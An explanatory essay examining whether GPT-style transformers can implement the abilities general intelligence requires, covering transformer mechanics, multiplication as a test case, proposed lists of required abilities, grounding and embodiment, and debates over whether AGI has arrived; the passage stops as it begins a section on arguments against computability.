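# Can a GPT-Style Transformer Implement the Abilities That General Intelligence Requires?

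## What a GPT-style transformer is and what is being asked of it

A GPT-style transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of text fragments and outputs a probability for every fragment that might come next. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly all of today's large language models are based on that architecture, including OpenAI's GPT series, which began a year later. Some researchers hold that such a network can never be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across the range of cognitive tasks. They argue that general intelligence depends on certain foundational abilities, such as forming new concepts and retaining what is learned from experience, and that a transformer trained to predict text cannot implement them.

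Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "transformer" covers and what "implement" means. Both terms are easier to define if we first describe the machine and consider a simpler task than general intelligence. Schoolbook long multiplication is a good choice because its steps are familiar and its answers are easy to check.

### From text to probabilities

Suppose the input is "12 times 34 is". A program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each an identifying number. The splits don't always fall where a reader would put them: one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Tokenizers also differ in how they split numbers. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), a study of multiplication errors in small models, notes that Llama 3 keeps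 a number of up to three digits whole, while the Qwen models take one digit at a time. With whole numbers, and ignoring spaces, the example becomes four tokens: "12", "times", "34" and "is".

Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers tuned during training. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which this vector, called an embedding, is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position, so that the network can distinguish "12 times 34" from "34 times 12". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of two models whose weights anyone can download. Both have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and each vector holds 2,880 numbers.

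The vectors now pass up through a stack of layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. Every layer begins with attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. At position $i$ the network multiplies the vector by three matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query with the keys of the positions so far:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad y_i=W^{O}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

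Here $d$ is the length of a key, $W^{O}$ is another matrix, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The exponentials and the division make up the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that add to one. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 give shares of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The output $y_i$ is a blend of the values in proportion to their shares.

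The sums stop at $i$, so each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions, which is why the attention is called causal. The vector at "34" can include information from "12", but not the reverse. A layer runs many such comparisons in parallel (64 "heads" in gpt-oss-120b), each with its own matrices. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the effect with the word "bat", whose vector may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

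After attention comes a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{ff}(x)=W_2\,\max(0,\;W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

The feed-forward layer expands the vector to a greater length, sets the negative entries to zero and reduces the result to the original length. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, feed-forward layers usually hold about two thirds of a model's parameters. In gpt-oss-120b they hold 115 billion out of 117 billion, because every layer has 128 alternative feed-forward networks and uses four of them for each token. Both attention and feed-forward layers add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the original input remains available to later layers.

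A final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "is", a good model puts most of the probability on "408". This completes one pass through the network. The software then picks a token, often with some randomness, appends it to the input and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce text as long as an essay. If the model writes out its working before the answer (12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360, together 408), that working is called a chain of thought, and each number in it becomes input for the tokens that follow.

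### Why results move only upward

A transformer contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the matrices. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the vectors, including queries, keys and values, that the network computes from the current input and the software later discards. Whatever a model picks up during a conversation is therefore stored in the text and the activations and does not change the weights, which is one reason why lasting learning is a major part of the dispute.

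The software stores the keys and values of all earlier positions, layer by layer, in a key-value cache, so a new token needs only its own column of computation. But the cache is a restricted memory. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes its contents as "depth-frozen", meaning that only higher layers at later positions can read what a layer produces.

Suppose that layer 20, at the position of "34", has computed the partial product 48. At the position of "is", only layers 21 and above can use that result. If a lower layer needs the 48, it must do without it or the network must compute it again lower down. Connecting a higher layer back to a lower one within the same position would be circular, as *Turbo Connection* (2026) explains, because the lower layer would have to wait for a result that depends on its own output. A connection from the top of one position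 to the bottom of the next would not be circular, but the computer would then have to process a training text token by token, whereas it can process every position at the same time if information never passes from a higher layer to a lower one.

In the standard design, information from the upper layers can return to the bottom layer only through the output token. This reduces a vector of 2,880 numbers to one choice among 201,088 tokens, which carries less than 18 bits. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives an example of the trouble this can cause. Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, then answered that the bank was highly likely to have an ATM. Mozer and colleagues explain the mistake with measurements that other researchers took inside a smaller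 model. There, the vector for "bank" comes to mean a river bank only in deep layers, so shallow layers at later words still use the ambiguous version. Newer models make this mistake much less often. A chain of thought avoids the problem by putting the conclusion into words, but Mozer and colleagues call that "a cop out" for inferences that people make without noticing. They object that this is inefficient and unnatural, which does not show that a transformer can't make the inference.

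### Training, and what comes after it

Training begins with random weights and a very large body of text. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and the loss measures how little probability went to the token that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The training procedure works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The formula has no term for arithmetic, so training on a page that contains "12 times 34 is 408" favors multiplication only to the extent that multiplying helps to predict the page.

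Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that training a predictor is central to modern AI, and that the many other methods in use are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models, measured on a sample of the company's code kept out of training, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models therefore still have much room to improve at the training task. But because this measure is an average over a large amount of code, we can't tell from it which abilities brought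 it down.

Developers no longer train these models only to predict the next token. After that stage, they fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes an attempt, a person or an automatic check scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model still outputs one token at a time, but reinforcement learning trains it to produce an outcome that somebody wants rather than to predict the next token of an existing text. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models this way to reason in chains of thought and to call tools, including a web browser and a Python interpreter.

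The same weights can perform very differently depending on how people run them. On the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% with its shortest reasoning setting and no tools. It scored 92.5% with the longest setting, and adding tools raised that to 97.9%.

### Architecture, objective and system

"GPT" can thus refer to an architecture (the layers and their wiring), a training objective (predict the next token), or an agent system built around the trained model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such agent system, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request for a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds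 of times before the user gets an answer. When the text nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute. None of this requires changing the model's weights.

A limit on one of these need not apply to the others. A proof that no single pass through a network of a certain size can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers would apply to the architecture, but it would not prevent a system from multiplying them by sending them to Python. The one-way flow of information is also part of the architecture, and training on next-token prediction does not require it. Wang and colleagues kept the next-token loss but fed the top layer's output back in with the next token, and their one-billion-parameter models matched or came close to standard ones trained on about one and a half times as much text. Similarly, even if predicting text would not lead a network to acquire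 some ability, reinforcement learning on the same network might.

A system's success also does not necessarily show that the network has the ability by itself. If a system multiplies by running Python, this shows that the model can call Python when it is needed and copy the digits correctly, but not that the network itself can multiply.

The statement "GPTs will never be generally intelligent" could mean that a larger model built and trained the way GPTs are now will fall short, that any transformer trained only to predict text will fall short, or that every system with a language model at its core will fall short. A person can accept the weakest of these claims and reject the others, and much of the evidence people cite is relevant to only one of them.

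### Expressible, learnable, realised

The word "implement" is just as loose. Asking whether a transformer could implement an ability can mean at least three things, and for multiplication, the answer is different for each.

A computation is *expressible* if some setting of the weights performs it, even if no one could find that setting. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) proves that integer multiplication is expressible by a transformer with a constant number of layers, provided that its numerical precision grows logarithmically with the input length and its width grows polynomially. Because a real network has a fixed width, the theorem shows that a suitable network exists for each length of number, but it does not provide a single network that works for all lengths.

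A computation is *learnable* if training on realistic data, with realistic computing power, actually arrives at such weights. Mozer and colleagues draw the same line when they separate the "constructability" of a solution from its "learnability". Here multiplication becomes awkward. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a tiny transformer of two layers on products of four-digit numbers. In long multiplication, with digits counted from the right, digit $k$ of the answer is

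$$c_k=(s_k+r_{k-1})\bmod 10,\qquad s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are digits of the two numbers and $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column before. The middle digits depend on many products at once. When the training examples contained only questions and answers, the network learned the digits at the two ends and never the middle ones. It got about 81% of single digits right and about 1% of whole answers, and a network with twelve layers did no better.

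Then Bai and colleagues changed only the training. They gave the network worked solutions and removed a few more tokens of the working at each stage until only the question and answer remained. The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy. In another run, they left out the worked solutions and added a second loss that trained the network to track the running sum $s_k+r_{k-1}$, which gave 99%. The architecture could therefore implement four-digit multiplication, and the earlier 1% was due to the training method.

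A network that multiplies accurately may have learned the general rule, which is what schools teach, or only how to handle a range of cases. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, cites an earlier success in which better training raised accuracy on five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9%, but objects that such gains hold only at fixed lengths. In Wei's own experiment, a small transformer learned to carry out one step of binary multiplication perfectly, but failed on numbers longer than those in training when it had to apply the step repeatedly. A different kind of network, with 321 parameters, updates each cell of a grid from its neighbours. It was trained on numbers of up to six bits and then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error.

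Finally, an ability is *realised* if a working system has it and can use it with a tolerable amount of resources. Qwen3.5-2B, one of the small models that Bolton and colleagues tested, correctly answered 56.4% of their multiplication problems, in which no operand was longer than four digits. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. It may therefore count as able to multiply for rough estimates, but not for bookkeeping. Larger models can handle longer numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of algebraic reasoning, found that the leading ones stayed above 50% accuracy on numbers of up to eight digits, but that every model failed at fifteen digits.

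Writing out the steps helps, but longer numbers take more computation. Multiplying two fifteen-digit numbers requires 225 single-digit products before any addition, and every token written takes another pass through the network. Errors also accumulate. If each product were right 99% of the time, independently of the rest, all 225 would be right about one time in ten. A call to Python can do the multiplication in one line of code, and production systems often use this method for large calculations. It gives the answer but doesn't show what the network itself can do.

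A network can express whatever it learns, because training can only find weights that exist. But a theorem that the weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them, and a failed training run is evidence first of all against that run's data and method. A system may also have an ability that its network can neither express nor learn, because a tool supplies it.

Multiplication is an easy example in one respect, because two lines of algebra define it and nobody needs to argue over whether a given output is a product. "Forming a new concept" has no such definition. Before we can ask whether some setting of the weights performs it, we have to specify the inputs and the outputs they would have to produce.

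## The argument that required abilities are missing

The case against GPT-style transformers often comes in pieces, with one author listing the abilities that general intelligence needs and another explaining why a transformer lacks one of them. Put together, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any general intelligence must have every one of the abilities A₁ to Aₙ.
2. A GPT-style transformer cannot implement at least one of these abilities.
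3. Therefore a GPT-style transformer cannot be generally intelligent.

This argument is only about one kind of network, although some writers make the broader claim that no computer program could be intelligent. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise or show that a word, most likely "cannot", changes meaning between lines.

If the ability isn't expressible, the conclusion holds in full, and only a different architecture would help. If it is expressible but not learnable, the conclusion covers only the training methods that people have tried or analyzed. For example, a small transformer seemed unable to learn four-digit multiplication until Bai and colleagues changed the training. If the ability just takes too much computation, the conclusion could stop being true when computing gets cheaper or when somebody gives the model a tool.

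The two premises can also be about different things. The first is about whatever we are calling intelligent, which for a person includes their memory and arguably their notebook. The evidence for the second is usually about the network alone, and often about a single pass. For example, a general intelligence may have to remember last week, and a transformer's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. But a system that writes notes and rereads them a week later could still have the required memory, unless notes are the wrong kind of memory, which would need a separate argument.

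### An early version, from 2020

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended both premises in a 2020 post, *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* GPT-3, the leading model at the time, has 96 layers. Byrnes described his confidence as very low, and in 2023 he added a note telling readers not to assume he still agreed with all or even most of the post. The post is still useful because he explained plainly which ability he thought was missing and why.

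The ability is searching over generative models. A generative model, in this sense, is a piece of knowledge that predicts what you would observe if something were true. To read a handwritten digit, the usual network takes in pixels and outputs a digit. A program that searches over generative models instead has ten models, each describing how one digit tends to look, and picks the one that fits the image best. Byrnes thinks that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, works somewhat like this on a vast scale, with models that can combine if their predictions don't conflict. "Purple" can combine with "jar" to make "purple jar", for example, but "stationary" can't combine with "dancing".

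Byrnes gave several reasons why general intelligence might need this kind of search. A longer search gives better results, as when you stare at a picture for a minute and finally see the camouflaged animal. It is also easier to learn what a given arrangement of lenses will do than to learn to go straight from the resolution you want to the right arrangement. With a search, you only need to know the former, because you can try out many arrangements in your head. Planning and thinking about what might have happened use much the same machinery.

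Byrnes's example of learning a concept is quantum capacitance, a term from physics. A student who reads a couple of descriptions can build a working idea of it from concepts they already have, and use the rest of what they know about physics to rule out most of the wrong versions. They may need few concrete examples or none. Byrnes said this kind of processing felt essential for AGI to him, but that he might be anthropomorphizing.

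Byrnes supported the second premise with an argument about efficiency. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, chooses moves by searching a tree of possible continuations, using search code written by DeepMind's engineers. A recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself, can in principle emulate any algorithm, including this one. But Byrnes guessed that it would have to use parallel hardware to imitate a step-by-step computer, then use that imitation computer to imitate a parallel search, which might be a million times less efficient than running the search directly.

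Tree search turned out to be a poor example, because a network called TreeQN builds a small tree of predicted futures inside itself without running anywhere near a million times slower. Its designers put the tree structure in by hand, though, so it is not evidence that training would discover search unaided. After discussion with readers, Byrnes replaced his claim about all deep neural networks with a narrower one: for any particular architecture, some kinds of information processing require an exorbitant amount of computation. This claim is much easier to defend but also much weaker, because it leaves open whether general intelligence needs any of those kinds.

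Byrnes also answered an objection based on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that exploit a lot of computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He agreed with Sutton but pointed out that this doesn't mean that every general method will work given enough computation. A plain feed-forward network, for example, is general but can't do what a transformer does, no matter how far it is scaled up.

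Byrnes was far from dismissive of GPT-3. He proposed that it had learned to approximate the brain's search, with each layer doing roughly one round of the process by which competing models settle their differences, and he was confident that it had human-like concepts. He expected trouble in learning, depth and reliability:

- **Learning.** Changing the weights takes far more examples than a person needs, which would make it difficult or impossible for a model to form concepts that humans don't already use and to add them permanently to its picture of the world. Byrnes expected a future GPT to master quantum capacitance from many texts, but doubted that it could do so from one good explanation, let alone invent the idea. He granted that activations adapt quickly to new text, but thought this would take a model only a couple of steps beyond familiar concepts.
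- **Depth.** A fixed number of layers limits how long the search can run, whereas a person can think a little longer.
- **Reliability.** A network that imitates another kind of processing may behave strangely in unusual cases. He was less sure of this.

The objection that a transformer's depth limits how much it can deliberate has held up least well. Models such as gpt-oss-120b do far better at competition mathematics when they can write a longer chain of thought. A defender of the objection could reply that the lower layers have to rebuild each written idea before the upper layers can add to it. That may limit how many new ideas a model can build on top of one another, but this is a narrower limit than a cap on deliberation.

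The objection about learning doesn't depend on the length of a single pass. Byrnes considered it the most serious of the three, and he returned to concept learning in 2026. He set aside GPT-3's lack of a body, a reward signal and vision because he thought OpenAI probably hadn't got around to adding them, which was a good guess for vision and reward.

### Lists of abilities

Byrnes started from one ability and a theory of the brain. Other researchers have tried to list everything that general intelligence needs, and their methods give quite different lists.

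Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of required abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on more than a century of intelligence testing. Psychologists give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. They explain each group by a broad ability, such as reasoning or visual processing, which covers many narrow ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that one version of the theory has 16 broad abilities and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. Their definition has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score.

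| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

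The project's website gives scores only for these two models, both now old. The most striking score is the zero for long-term memory storage, which includes recalling the gist of a story later or sticking to a user's preferences over time without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this result to amnesia and call long context windows and external search "capability contortions", workarounds that use a strength to hide a weakness.

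But the zero supports the second premise only weakly. It shows that two products lacked an ability when tested. GPT-4 also scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, and two years later GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a memory module might store long-term memories by continually adjusting a model's weights, and they don't claim that a transformer could never store them.

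There is also a mismatch between their total and the argument. The first premise requires every ability, whereas an average lets a strong one make up for a missing one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the average for this reason, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, whatever points it earns for speed. With the ten scores $s_1,\dots,s_{10}$ each on a scale from 0 to 1, compare

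$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{10}s_i\Big)^{1/10}$$

GPT-5 scores 0.57 on the ordinary average but 0 on the geometric mean, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together and one of them is zero. Someone who accepts the first premise should prefer the geometric mean. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by a lack of memory, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

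Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others. The paper hypothesizes that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

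This claim is more modest than the first premise. A system can fail at some tasks that most people can do and still be good at many others. Burnell and colleagues call the framework a starting point. They propose to test each system on private tasks, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage of these adults that the system beats on each faculty. They published no scores for real systems. Good tests were scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a hackathon to build the missing ones.

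The two groups disagree about whether to test the model alone or with its tools. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a search tool conceals a defect in the model's memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers increasingly don't disclose how the parts fit together and because people will use the whole system anyway. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model would count as more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A system that keeps notes in a file could therefore fail a memory test under the first approach and pass it under the second, even if both groups agree about what it did.

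The longest list is in *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), which looks for structural properties that a general intelligence must have. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and uses speculative fiction as a source of ideas but not of evidence. He includes a property only if it meets four criteria: any general intelligence must need it, not just the human kind; it must not follow from another item on the list; it must belong to a level of description that no other item captures; and at least two independent fields must support it. This reduced thirty candidates to 23. He examines six in depth and leaves the other 17 as candidates for further study.

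Bakshi's main claim is that these constraints can't be reduced to one another, just as economics can't be reduced to physics. Money can be coins, shells or entries in a database, so no physical description fits all money and nothing else. He infers that no single architectural advance can produce AGI, and neither can scaling alone, and he makes five predictions whose failure could prove him wrong.

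I don't think the inference works, even if the constraints are irreducible. Irreducibility limits how we can explain things, but one change can still have many effects. As a child's brain matures, the child gets better at speaking, trading and keeping promises, even though nobody can define a promise in terms of neurons. Scaling might likewise satisfy several of Bakshi's constraints at once, and we would need experiments to find out whether it does.

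### Necessary, or merely human

Each of these lists is based on the study of humans, the only agreed example of general intelligence. Bakshi acknowledges that the field is working from a sample of one. This makes it hard to distinguish the abilities any general intelligence would need from those humans merely happen to have.

Intelligence tests are a weak guide to which abilities general intelligence requires, because they measure how people differ. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would never appear as a factor, however much depended on it. Some abilities that do appear are plainly optional. A person deaf from birth would lose most of the 10% of the total score that Hendrycks and colleagues give to auditory processing, which includes keeping a musical beat, but nobody would conclude that the person lacks general intelligence. Speed may not be required either. Hendrycks and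 colleagues also give it 10%, and include a test of drawing circles with a mouse, but Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware.

This is acceptable in a definition of human-level AI, because Hendrycks and colleagues set out to compare machines with a well-educated adult, and most such adults can hear. But it is a problem when someone uses the list to support the first premise, which is about any general intelligence.

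It is less clear whether general intelligence requires long-term memory. People with severe amnesia can lose the ability to form new lasting memories of events and still reason and hold a conversation, which suggests that a general intelligence can do without this ability for a time. They spent years learning before the amnesia, so lasting memory may still be necessary for becoming generally intelligent. But a transformer also does its lasting learning beforehand, in training. A machine in use therefore needs to store new memories only if general intelligence includes continuing to learn, as some definitions say it does.

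Bakshi's own definition is the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. He builds it from François Chollet's emphasis on how efficiently a system picks up new skills and from a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ ranges over all computable environments, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The formula contains no list of abilities. An agent without memory would get less reward in environments where memory helps, which would lower its total, but the definition sets no score below which an agent stops being intelligent. A missing ability alone therefore can't justify the word "cannot"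 in the conclusion.

Bakshi derives a requirement from his definition by adding the test that a property is necessary if a system without it would fail across some non-trivial class of domains. The test is sensible but hard to apply by argument alone, because one has to show that no other method would succeed in those domains. AlphaZero gives some reason for caution, since it plays chess without thinking about it as people do.

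The strength of the argument depends largely on whether each listed ability is a result or a mechanism. Burnell and colleagues deliberately describe what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. Byrnes's search over generative models is a mechanism. It is easier to show that a transformer lacks a particular mechanism than that it can't achieve a result, but much harder to show that every general intelligence needs that mechanism. The argument fails if its defender describes an ability as a result in the first premise and as a mechanism in the second.

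### Grounding and embodiment

The oldest candidate for a missing ability is connecting symbols to the things they stand for. The question of how symbols get this connection is called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would find each word defined by other Chinese words, and would never learn what any of them refers to. A network trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

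Bakshi illustrates his method with grounding. AI researchers ask whether a model's tokens connect to anything beyond other tokens. Anthropologists observe that people build concepts from handling and perceiving things. A lawyer would add that an agent can't be a witness or make a contract if its words don't refer to the shared world, and an economist would add that markets can't function on representations that don't refer to real conditions.

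These considerations are less independent than they seem. The anthropological one describes how humans acquire concepts, and under the necessity criterion we shouldn't generalize from that. The legal one concerns standing as much as ability, since young children have grounded concepts but can't make most binding contracts. Courts and markets need statements that reliably match the facts, but whether a machine can supply them without a human kind of grounding is the question at issue.

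Supporters of embodiment go further and argue that intelligence needs a body acting in a real environment. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence presents their case in a chapter of its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). They say that writers leave out the everyday knowledge they expect readers to share, and that an agent can get this knowledge only by interacting with the world. Watching videos isn't enough either, they argue, because an agent can learn which things go together by observing but has to act to test what causes what.

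This is a good argument for interaction but a much weaker one for a body. A coding agent such as Codex performs a small experiment in cause and effect when it changes a line of a program, runs it and reads the error message. The chapter says that embodiment is sufficient for learning and testing causal models but "not strictly necessary", and it includes simulated worlds among the places where robots can learn. Of the AI community members who chose to answer its survey questions on embodiment, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but only 20% thought that embodied AI research makes robotics essential.

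People also have many concepts that they never got from their senses. Most of what anyone knows about the Congress of Vienna, for example, came from words. A defender of grounding can reply that such concepts build on others that came from experience, such as those of a room, a quarrel and a border. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that even abstract ideas grow out of bodily ones through metaphor. That is plausible for people, but it leaves open whether a network could reach the same structure starting from text, by working out what the world must be like for people to write about it as they do. Researchers can partly check this by looking inside trained networks.

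Developers have meanwhile made the text-only case less relevant. GPT-5 scored four out of ten for vision and six out of ten for hearing, so its words had some connection to images and sounds. People who are blind from birth or paralyzed show that general intelligence doesn't need any particular sense or the free use of limbs, although they all still have bodies. That leaves the requirement that a system's symbols have some reliable connection to what they are about. This may well be necessary, but the transformer architecture doesn't prevent it, because images and the results of actions can enter the network as vectors just as words do.

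A committed supporter of embodiment won't accept this division. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors, whereas the AAAI chapter describes intelligence as extending into the body and its interaction with the environment. On that view, a list of purely mental abilities leaves out part of intelligence itself. But then the claim that a disembodied program isn't intelligent follows from how supporters of embodiment define intelligence, and tests of what the program can do won't settle it.

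### The claim that AGI has already arrived

The researcher Abram Demski holds that modern transformers already are AGI. If he is right, then either transformers have all the abilities said to be required for general intelligence, or some of those abilities aren't required.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend a similar view in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and they discussed the question for a year, according to Johnson, writing for the University of California. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems with general intelligence. They start from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation, and argue that Turing would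 be satisfied.

The history of the term gives some support to people who argue that required abilities are missing. As Burnell and colleagues recount, Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the phrase again in 2001, and the book for which he suggested it described systems that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were created. A chatbot that writes code and discusses medieval history can handle a variety of problems, but it does less well against Gubrud's standard of essentially any operation. It is also debatable whether solving a new problem within one conversation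 counts as learning.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* article, objects that the article moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they meant the same thing. A system can be general in the sense that it isn't confined to one kind of task and still fall well short of a person in some respects. A model can also meet one definition and fail another. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, contrasts an earlier definition that required only "a wide range" of tasks with the ten-part list of Hendrycks and colleagues, on which GPT-5 scored little more than half.

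The claim that AGI is already here refutes the argument only if both sides mean the same thing by general intelligence. Someone who defines it as breadth can say that transformers have it and that permanent memory was therefore never required, while someone who defines it as matching a well-educated adult can point to the score of zero for memory storage. They may agree about every test result. A defender of the argument who wants to make a claim about the world has to choose a definition first, and then show that transformers can't acquire the missing ability.

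### What AI researchers expect

People who doubt that transformers will achieve general intelligence often cite a survey that accompanied the AAAI report. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) attributes the report to a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who drew on feedback from the wider community. The survey had 475 participants, and 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

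The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the 76% result as a judgment on language models, but the survey question covers all current approaches and doesn't mention transformers. The question is also about scaling, so the result doesn't measure opinion on new training methods or added components. Participants could choose which topics to answer (31% answered the questions on embodiment), so the 76% may come from a smaller and more interested group than the full 475. They answered before GPT-5 came out.

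The panel named abilities it thought were missing, including long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events and causal reasoning. These overlap a good deal with the lists above. But a researcher who expects a transformer with a better memory system to become an AGI could still have answered "very unlikely", because adding a memory system goes beyond scaling.

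## Arguments that no program could model or learn general intelligence

Some researchers think no computer program could be generally intelligent, so the particular weaknesses of transformers hardly matter. If they are right, we don't need to list the required abilities or test any model for them. But their arguments apply to every other architecture too, so anyone who expects a different kind of network to succeed where transformers fail has to reject those arguments.

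Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the arguments against language models by the obstacle they propose. The proposed obstacles are that human-level language use is impossible to compute, would take far too long to compute, requires more data to learn than anyone could collect, cannot be represented by the network, or is not a computational process at all. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these arguments are about learning, even when they seem to be about something else.

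The physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known defender of the view that intelligence can't be computed. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent program for proving statements of arithmetic will fail to prove some true ones, and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true. But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the program is consistent, and people are often wrong about consistency. Two newer arguments are based on how hard it is to get a good enough model of human behavior from data.

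### Complex systems and a losing gamble

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that AGI is mathematically impossible, a view they have defended since their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* compares their claim that the brain isn't a computer to earlier arguments by Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

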